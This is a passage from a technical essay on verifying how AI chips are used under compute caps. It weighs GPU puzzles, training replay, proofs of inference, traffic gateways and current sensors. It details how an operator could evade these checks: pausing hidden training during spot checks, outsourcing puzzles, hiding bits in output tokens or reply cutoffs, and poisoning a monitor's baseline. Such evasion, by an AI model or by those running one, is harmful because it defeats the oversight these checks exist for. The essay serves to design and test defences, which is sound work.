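This operator has hidden nothing. The 5% is the 2% that was out of service plus the 3% that the verifier did not credit because it assumed better programming. But the account would look the same if the operator had reached 47% and used the spare time for something secret. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, possibly with compensation.

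### Where puzzles would fit

The main proposals for compute accounting rely on methods other than puzzles. Baker and colleagues combine sensors with checks of the declared work. Scher and Thiergart would have each data centre keep a registry of what its chips did, which a verifier could check in part by re-running some of the work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can see the chip's data and instructions. These processors could pool their records and certify that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing its exact size. Such hardware would make puzzles largely unnecessary, but Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

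Monfared and colleagues propose puzzles for GPUs as a way to measure how busy a chip is. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a target of accounting for more than 95% of computation by "proof of work", but uses the phrase to mean re-running declared jobs and comparing the computing they need with the servers' capacity. The idea of using puzzles to account for a data centre's idle time is an inference from these two lines of work, and nobody appears to have tried it at scale.

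Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could inflate its declared work, for example by submitting the same job twice or adding calculations it never ran to the code. Puzzles would have an advantage over the other entries because neither trick works with matrices that come from a fresh random challenge.

Checking the puzzles would also take little work. At 75% of peak speed, the idle chips would compute about 77 billion products of the 32,768 × 32,768 matrices used earlier. Cankaya points out that the number of random checks a verifier needs depends on the accuracy it wants, not on the amount of computing it monitors. If the chips commit to their results and 3,000 randomly chosen products are all genuine, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the 77 billion are fake.

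### What a 5% gap could hide

Current laws use computing thresholds to impose duties on developers, not to ban models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ FLOP. A draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2025 would instead prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

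The table shows how long a hidden run would take to reach each threshold if it used 5% of the 10,000 chips. The last column assumes the same efficiency as the declared run.

| Threshold | Source | Time at peak speed | Time at 45% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI researchers' draft treaty | 23 days | 51 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 7.6 months | 17 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California law | 6.3 years | 14 years |

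An account with a 5% gap would therefore be good enough to enforce a cap of 10²⁶ at this site but nearly useless for enforcing a cap of 10²⁴. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post announcing a survey of verification proposals, suggests that every policy may have a "breakdown point", below which training runs are too small to police.

Larger sites also require greater accuracy. If the chips run at peak speed, a verifier would have to account for about 97% of the capacity of 10,000 chips to keep a year's unexplained work below 10²⁵ FLOP, and 99.7% for 100,000 chips. Baker and colleagues expect the problem to get harder over time, as better chips and algorithms make violations easier.

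### Code that is faster than expected

To turn puzzle answers into chip-hours, the verifier divides the number of operations by the speed it thinks a chip can reach. Suppose it assumes 75% of peak, but the operator has written code that reaches 85%. The operator then needs only 88% of the credited time (75 ÷ 85) and can use the other 12% for other work. In the example, that 12% is 237,000 chip-hours, which raises the real gap from 5% to 8.3% of the month. If all the chips ran puzzles all month, the spare time would be enough for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed.

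Assuming 85% from the start would not solve the problem, because an honest operator whose code runs at 75% would then be unable to account for 12% of its puzzle time.

A better puzzle can narrow this gap. The verifier can pick a calculation that programmers have already spent years speeding up, publish it well in advance, and offer a prize for faster code. It can then give the best program to every operator. Sharing a puzzle program is easier than helping an operator make a training run more efficient, because the puzzle program contains no secrets.

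The remaining uncertainty is in the hardware. Power and temperature limit how fast a chip can run, so better cooling can make the same code run faster. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, during which speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. They also caution that a manufacturer might collude with the operator and misstate a chip's peak speed. A verifier could compare the chip with one it knows, or take a sample apart and scan it, but both require physical access.

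Misjudging the declared training run would cause a larger error, since the run takes up most of the month's chip-hours. If the operator reached 55% of peak speed instead of the assumed 47%, the run would leave another 702,000 chip-hours free, or nearly 10% of the month's total, and no puzzle could correct the 47% estimate.

### Answers from another machine

Outsourcing undermines a test of one chip, but it matters less when the verifier is adding up the capacity of a whole site. If every chip has puzzles to solve and one H100 solves another's, the first chip has less time for its own puzzles. The second chip gains the time that the first loses, so the site's total free time is unchanged.

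The total is wrong only if a machine missing from the verifier's list helps with the puzzles. Even then, the operator doesn't gain any computing power overall, because it could have used that machine for the secret work directly. But it might gain a better place to do that work. Training a large model usually needs fast links between chips, whereas each puzzle can run on its own, so scattered machines could do the puzzles while the well-connected chips in the data centre did the secret work.

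Puzzles that use matrix multiplication and have short deadlines limit which machines can help solve them. Somebody still has to inspect the site to find out what its chips are connected to.

### Chips missing from the list

A proof-of-work puzzle cannot reveal a chip that never receives it. Baker and colleagues treat finding undeclared chips as a separate task from accounting for declared ones, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* does not cover it.

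Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips themselves rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Covert sites may be hard to find, and improvements in distributed training could let many sites work as one, but the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also describes computing power as concentrated in a few companies. Inspectors could record chips as they leave the factory, or visit sites to check what operators have declared.

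MIRI's *Summary* compares these visits to inspections under the START nuclear treaties. Inspectors would count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. They could start almost immediately with current technology, but states would have to let them in. Chips could also report their approximate location by exchanging signals with several distant servers. But an attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, and current chips are not secure enough against a well-funded state.

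The inspectors may have to visit many data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes that developers will be able to train large models across several data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, small data centres need monitoring too.

Any computing done on chips missing from the list adds to the computing left unexplained in the account. If the operator in the example had 500 undeclared H100s as well as the unexplained 5%, it could do up to 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden work a month and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than four months. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this, for instance by limiting each kind of gap to half the amount that would matter.

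Puzzles can help with one part of the count, confirming that the declared chips are still there. If the operator had secretly moved 500 of its 10,000 H100s elsewhere, a simultaneous test of all 10,000 should come up 5% short. Ten minutes of testing a week would be enough, and would use only 0.1% of the chips' time. But the test would miss the shortfall if the remaining chips were 5% faster than the verifier thought, or if solutions from the missing chips still arrived in time from their new location. The test is an easy addition to counting the chips in person, but it can't replace it.

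### Lower-precision arithmetic

An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in BF16, but a chip that spends an hour on BF16 puzzles has none of that hour left for FP8 work. The credit for puzzle time is therefore sound as long as the chip did the puzzles in BF16.

The verifier can ensure this by choosing numbers that need BF16's full precision. An operator who wanted to use the faster FP8 circuits would then have to split each number into two parts and compute three or four products instead of one. Even at twice the speed, this would take longer than doing the puzzle in BF16.

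Precision has a larger effect on how much work fits into the unexplained time. The 358,000 unexplained chip-hours are enough for 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in BF16 or 2.6 × 10²⁴ in FP8. Newer chips also have 4-bit formats, which are faster still. California's threshold counts integer and floating-point operations alike, so an FP8 run could reach it in half the time a BF16 run would need.

A verifier should therefore count in chip-hours and convert only the remainder into operations, using the fastest number format in which somebody could train a model. To do this conversion, it needs to know exactly which chips are installed, which it can't learn from a proof-of-work puzzle.

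### Electricity and lost service

A busy H100 could use around 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Running puzzles for 2.016 million chip-hours would then use about 3 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost $240,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the whole site's capacity is worth $14.4 million a month, so the electricity for the puzzles would cost 1.7% of that.

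Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. By that rough standard, the electricity is affordable but not negligible.

Lost service could be much more expensive. If the puzzles displaced paying customers for the same 28% of the month, the operator would lose about $4 million. Running puzzles only on idle chips avoids most of this loss, provided that a chip can return to work quickly. With the matrices used here, each multiplication takes about a tenth of a second and needs less than 10 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. A chip could often keep its usual model loaded, drop the puzzle when a customer's request arrives, and lose only the unfinished multiplication.

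A chip that answers users' questions, however, may sit idle for only a few hundredths of a second between requests, which is too short to finish one matrix product of this size. Smaller matrices would fit into shorter gaps but are less efficient to check. A busy chatbot service could therefore have a good deal of unused capacity that puzzles never fill.

### Testing some chips or all of them

Testing a random selection of chips takes far less computing than keeping every idle chip busy. If the operator is using 500 of its 10,000 chips for secret training, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, as with the memory queries earlier.

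But the verifier may select a chip that is doing secret work and still fail to catch it. As with the spot checks described earlier, the operator can pause the work when the challenge arrives and resume it afterwards. Chips that the verifier did not select can also help with the answers, so the argument that free time only moves around the site no longer holds. A successful spot check shows that the site could spare one chip's worth of computing for a few seconds, but it is little evidence of what the site was computing in the hour before.

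Cankaya argues that random sampling can deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret, because a single discovery would expose it. Sampling works well when cheating leaves a permanent trace. If an operator commits to a false record, the verifier can select that record weeks later and find the error. But a program that pauses for ten seconds leaves no such evidence in the puzzle's answers.

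Continuous puzzles create a permanent record. Each idle chip works through its list of products, and the length of the list shows how long the chip spent on them. The verifier can check a random sample of the products instead of sampling the chips. This keeps the verifier's work small, but the operator has to pay for electricity on every idle chip. The method also covers only time that the operator has declared as idle. If a chip's declared job is fake, the chip is given no puzzles during that time, so the method would not detect the fake job.

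### Switching the chips off

If a chip has nothing to do for days at a time, the operator can switch it off. This saves electricity, and an inspector can confirm that the chip is off from its lack of power use and heat. The verifier doesn't have to estimate how fast anyone's code runs.

A verifier that trusts power meters doesn't need puzzles to account for idle time, even when the chips stay on. An idle H100 draws only a fraction of the power of a busy one, so a meter can be used to tell them apart. The first of Baker and colleagues' methods counts only active chip-hours, which they suggest measuring with electricity meters on the servers.

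Baker and colleagues recommend inspections to look for hidden cables, generators without meters and tampering with the meters themselves. Puzzles do not depend on the meters, so they could provide a second check with different weaknesses. But puzzles are of little use unless inspectors can count the chips, and a state that allows this will probably let them install meters too. Puzzles seem most useful before the meters are in place, or when one side suspects that the other has found a way to evade them.

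The two sides could also set up the chips together. *notes on software based compute usage verification* describes a scenario in which all the GPUs are put in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician jointly configure each one to run a single approved model. Harack and colleagues propose something less drastic: each state would keep its own data centres and install simple monitoring devices in them, and a separate data centre that both sides have verified would run the confidential checks.

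Puzzles are worth considering because states and companies may want to keep using their chips on their own premises. AI assistants earn money and people depend on them, so a pause in AI development might be easier to agree on if it left them running. These services need spare chips ready for when demand rises, because restarting a server and loading a large model can take several minutes. Such chips alternate between permitted work and waiting. Puzzles could account for the longer waits but not for the permitted work, which takes up 67% of the month in the example. The operator deserves credit for that work only if the declared training run really took place.

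## Finding out which computation ran

Puzzles and memory tests limit how much undeclared work a chip could have done, but they do not show which computation it ran as its declared work. Training and inference, for example, can keep a chip's tensor cores equally busy. Training repeats the matrix multiplications of inference and adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight and is also mostly matrix multiplication.

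A total count of operations leaves the same gap, because it doesn't show how the operations were divided among training runs. The operator in the earlier example did 8.2 × 10²⁴ operations of declared training in a month. After two such months the total is 1.6 × 10²⁵, which could be two runs that each stay under a cap of 10²⁵ operations or one run that exceeds it.

Cankaya argues that totals, such as the operations spent on training or the split between training and inference, are not enough to rule out covert AI development. An agreement might also restrict what people use a model for or which data its developers train it on, and totals don't help check either restriction. Cankaya therefore wants evidence about individual jobs, chiefly their input and output tokens. Slightly different models can produce the same text, so the evidence might also include hashes of intermediate results.

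Compared with a proof of work, every method of identifying a computation either takes more computing to check or requires more trust.

### Repeating parts of a training run

The most direct check is to redo some of the work. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning to help resolve disputes over who had trained a model. During training, the prover regularly saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, along with the data and settings used between them. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. Rounding differs between machines, so the verifier accepts weights that are close enough.

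That tolerance helped undermine the scheme. In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues produced false records that passed the check and took much less computation than real training. A year later Congyu Fang and colleagues, including Jia, found forgeries that took even less computation and worked under a wider range of settings. They concluded that nobody could make the check provably robust without a better understanding of how neural networks learn. In the terms used for proofs of work, the scheme was complete but not sound.

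Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud introduced proof-of-training-data in 2023 to show which data a model was trained on. Their verifier relies on the fact that a model does better on examples it has just trained on than on similar ones it has not yet trained on. A genuine checkpoint shows this effect for the data used just before it was saved, and the verifier can test for it without repeating the training. The checks caught every attack known at the time from the proof-of-learning literature, but they may not catch new ones.

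Exact repetition has since become more realistic. Identical settings usually give identical bits, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites kernels, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in April 2026, whose results stay the same even when the batch size changes. If the operator logs its software versions, batches, random seeds and how it divided work between chips, the verifier can reproduce the rounding on identical hardware, or in a simulator like the one by Badash and colleagues. Most of this evidence comes from inference, and training on thousands of chips also requires a fixed order for combining their results.

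Exact replay removes the tolerance, because only one set of weights is correct after each step. It also makes the check more like a proof of work, since nobody knows a general way to find those weights without doing the computation. An operator could still train on worthless data, much as Pearl's miners can multiply random matrices, but that would use up capacity without hiding anything.

The remaining difficulty is confidentiality, because repeating the work requires loading the operator's weights and data. Cankaya proposes repeating it inside the operator's own facility, on ordinary AI chips that receive the inputs but never the result the operator claimed. A small device that the verifier trusts then compares the claimed result with the new one. The verifier doesn't have to trust the replay chips, because even a chip that someone has tampered with can't copy an answer it hasn't received.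 The operator still has to trust that nothing leaks out of the facility.

### How many checks are enough

The sampling rule for puzzle answers also works for an operator's records. If a share p of the records is false, n random checks will find none of the false ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After 3,000 clean checks, the verifier can be 95% confident that p is below 0.1%, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. This upper limit on p is roughly 3/n, so it is 1% after 300 clean checks and 0.01% after 30,000. These figures hold for a fleet of any size, but 0.1% is more work in a larger fleet.

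Suppose the declared run, which took about 5 million chip-hours, consisted of 800,000 training steps. Repeating 3,000 of them takes 0.375% of the run, or 18,900 chip-hours. A verifier with 100 chips of the same kind would need eight days. By comparison, a single chip could repeat 3,000 of the matrix products from the earlier puzzles in less than four minutes, even without Freivalds' check.

The operator also has to supply the weights from just before each chosen step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at 12 bytes per parameter, one checkpoint takes 1.2 terabytes. Saving a checkpoint every hundred steps would take 9.6 petabytes. The operator could commit to a hash of the weights after every step, save only every hundredth checkpoint, and recompute the steps in between on request. Answering 3,000 random requests would mean repeating about a sixth of the run.

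With 300 requests, it would take only about 2%. The verifier could then conclude that fewer than 1% of the steps were false. One percent of the steps is 8.2 × 10²² operations, which is under a tenth of the strictest cap discussed above, so the looser audit may be good enough for a single run.

Inference jobs vary more in size than training steps do. If the verifier were equally likely to check every job, an operator could falsify a few very large ones and probably escape detection. The verifier should select each job with a probability proportional to the computing the operator claims for it.

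Sampling also covers only the records the operator submits. It can't catch a hidden job that has no record, so the verifier has to limit such jobs by compute accounting or some other means.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets a company show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model's weights. The company first publishes a commitment to the weights. It then proves that running the committed model on a given input produces the given output.

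*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how such proofs work. The prover writes the calculation as equations over a finite number system and commits to the intermediate values. A method called sumcheck then tests the matrix products. Each entry of a product is a long sum, and sumcheck checks a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number that the prover could not have predicted, much like the random vector in Freivalds' check. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

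The best-known system for language models is zkLLM, which Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published in 2024. It took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,000 proofs take 669 GPU-hours, which 28 GPUs could complete in a day. Those GPUs would be 0.014% of the 200,000-GPU fleet that Cankaya considers, which handles about 17 billion requests a day. Even if all 3,000 proofs passed, up to 17 million of the day's records could still be false.

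Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve and suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. *Sable* gives detailed figures for both systems, and the last column below is derived from those figures.

| System | Model | Proving speed on one GPU | Size of a proof | GPU time for 3,000 proofs |
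|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 tokens per second (A100) | Under 200 kB | 669 hours, at 2,048 tokens each |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 44 tokens per second (RTX PRO 6000) | 135 MiB | 77 hours, at 4,096 tokens each |
| FlashProve | 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 tokens per second (H100) | 18.8 MB | 7.7 hours, at 1,024 tokens each |

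A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random choices between likely words. By default, a FlashProve proof confirms only one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. Unlike FlashProve, Sable does not hide the model's weights. About 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a secret model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

Like a proof of work, these proofs are much easier to check than to produce. One processor core checks a Sable proof in 19 seconds, though that is far longer than one hash takes. Making the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Proving every reply would therefore be impractical, but at an overhead of 50 times, proving one request in 5,000 adds only 1% to the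 computing.

The verifier doesn't have to trust any chip or see any confidential data, but it must trust the cryptography. zkLLM's commitments use elliptic curves, one of the methods that the December 2026 warnings called into question. Sable and FlashProve use hash functions instead.

Both newer systems prove an integer version of the model, which doesn't always give the same answers as the original. The most likely token differed between FlashProve's integer version and the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. An operator would have to serve the integer version to customers for the proofs to match what the chips ran.

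*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the ordinary floating-point program unchanged and proving only random samples of each calculation, with a tolerance for rounding. The default settings are so loose that a provider could leave out just under half of the computation in each category and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples and so more proving.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) goes further in that direction. Its prover commits to all intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. The verifier checks them in about 12 milliseconds. In the same comparison, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an answer from a 7-billion-parameter model. The lighter proof must also include the weights along the path, so each proof discloses a little of the model.

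Song points out that a proof of inference shows that the provider holds a valid record of the computation. It does not show which GPU did the work, so outsourcing is as much of a problem here as it is for puzzles. The chip under inspection could have been training something else while another chip ran the inference.

Training is harder to prove than inference. Xia and colleagues cite a system that proves one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which adjusts a small add-on and leaves the main model fixed. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a step took two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as running it. If that ratio held for full training, proving 3,000 of the 800,000 steps in the example would take almost four times as much computing as the whole run.

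*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids that overhead by proving instead that a finished model performs as well as claimed on inputs the auditor chooses. Proving this took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens. However, good performance is weak evidence that a developer kept to a cap on training, because one who used ten times the permitted computing could pass just as easily.

### Recording what enters and leaves

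Replay and cryptographic proofs both start from the operator's records, and a verifier may want evidence from a source other than the operator. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, from June 2026, proposes a gateway on every data link between a cluster and the outside world. The gateway hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. The verifier later picks some of the hashes, and the operator must produce the matching data and show that the declared jobs account for it.

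Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive optical splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics, gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. The gateway also overwrites parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, such as unused fields and exact packet timing. When a replacement has to be random, each side commits to a number before either number is revealed, and the gateway combines the two.

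Unlike a puzzle, the design puts no load on the AI chips. But it depends on physical inspection, because a single unrecorded link would defeat it. It is also untested on real hardware. A Python simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical link carries 100 gigabits. Its designers point to existing equipment that does similar work at full speed, and expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

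The gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden training from leaving the cluster, though it would not stop the training itself. If replay has to tolerate small rounding differences, an operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token of ordinary output. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay could prevent most of this leakage.

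Smaller leaks are harder to close. An operator could encode a message in the points at which it cuts off some replies, then blame the interruptions on hardware faults. At normal failure rates, the operator's fleet could send out about a kilobit a day, which is far too little to move a model but enough to report the results of a thousand yes-or-no experiments.

### Measuring the current a GPU draws

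A verifier can also look for hidden work by measuring the current a chip draws. Kimpson clamped a coil around a supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the GPU trained a model, ran inference, did other work or sat idle. The verifier first records the current during permitted work, here inference and idling. It then fits a statistical model to those recordings and uses it to flag anything different, so it needs no examples of forbidden work.

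The model classified current in five-second windows. It flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, an alarm went off when the model flagged three of five successive windows. This caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

One false alarm occurred in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Only 29 minutes of that work was inference, so the true rate for a busy chip could be much higher. Even at one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, inspectors monitoring 10,000 GPUs would get about 1,100 an hour.

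The method's main weakness is its reliance on a recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor signalled an alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, so the verifier would at least notice the mistake. It is more dangerous if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, because the monitor can then classify training as normal. It would miss hidden training and still raise no alarm on permitted work, so the verifier would see no sign of a problem.

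Kimpson suggests testing the monitor with work that the verifier knows to be training. This exposes some faulty monitors, but one faulty monitor recognised openly run training and missed a disguised version, so the test has to resemble whatever the operator might be hiding. The verifier also has to witness the recording, and has to repeat it over several days because recordings from a single session led to false alarms on 29% of inference windows from other days.

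Unlike a puzzle, the coil uses none of the chip's time, and analysing its signal needs little computing. But the verifier has to control the sensor and keep the operator away from it. The evidence is limited to one GPU and a model of 168 million parameters, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. An operator that serves many models would have to let the verifier record each kind of work. Because the permitted work in Kimpson's experiment included no training, the experiment does not show whether a verifier could use current to distinguish a declared training run from a secret one.

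### Where a timed puzzle could help

A hidden job may have no record to sample and may send almost nothing through the gateway. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* acknowledges this and calls for a separate check on how much computing the chips do. Timed puzzles could provide part of that check by taking up capacity on chips with no declared work. Replay, proofs of inference and traffic records all leave that capacity unexamined.

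Puzzles might also make the measurements of electrical current more useful, though nobody appears to have tried this. If the verifier sends a matrix puzzle to one GPU at a random moment, the current to that GPU should change at once and stay changed until the answer arrives. Seeing this change would show that the sensor works. It would also make outsourcing harder, because the operator would have to keep the registered chip busy with something that draws current in the same way.

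The verifier would first have to record the puzzle as permitted work. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI, which included plain matrix multiplication, so an undeclared puzzle would probably set it off. But adding the puzzle to the recording could make it easier to disguise training as a puzzle.

A memory challenge could help protect the recording. If random data fills nearly all of the chip's fast memory while the verifier records the chip idling, little room remains for a hidden model, and holding the data barely changes the power draw. This would work less well for recordings of inference, because the permitted model also needs the memory.
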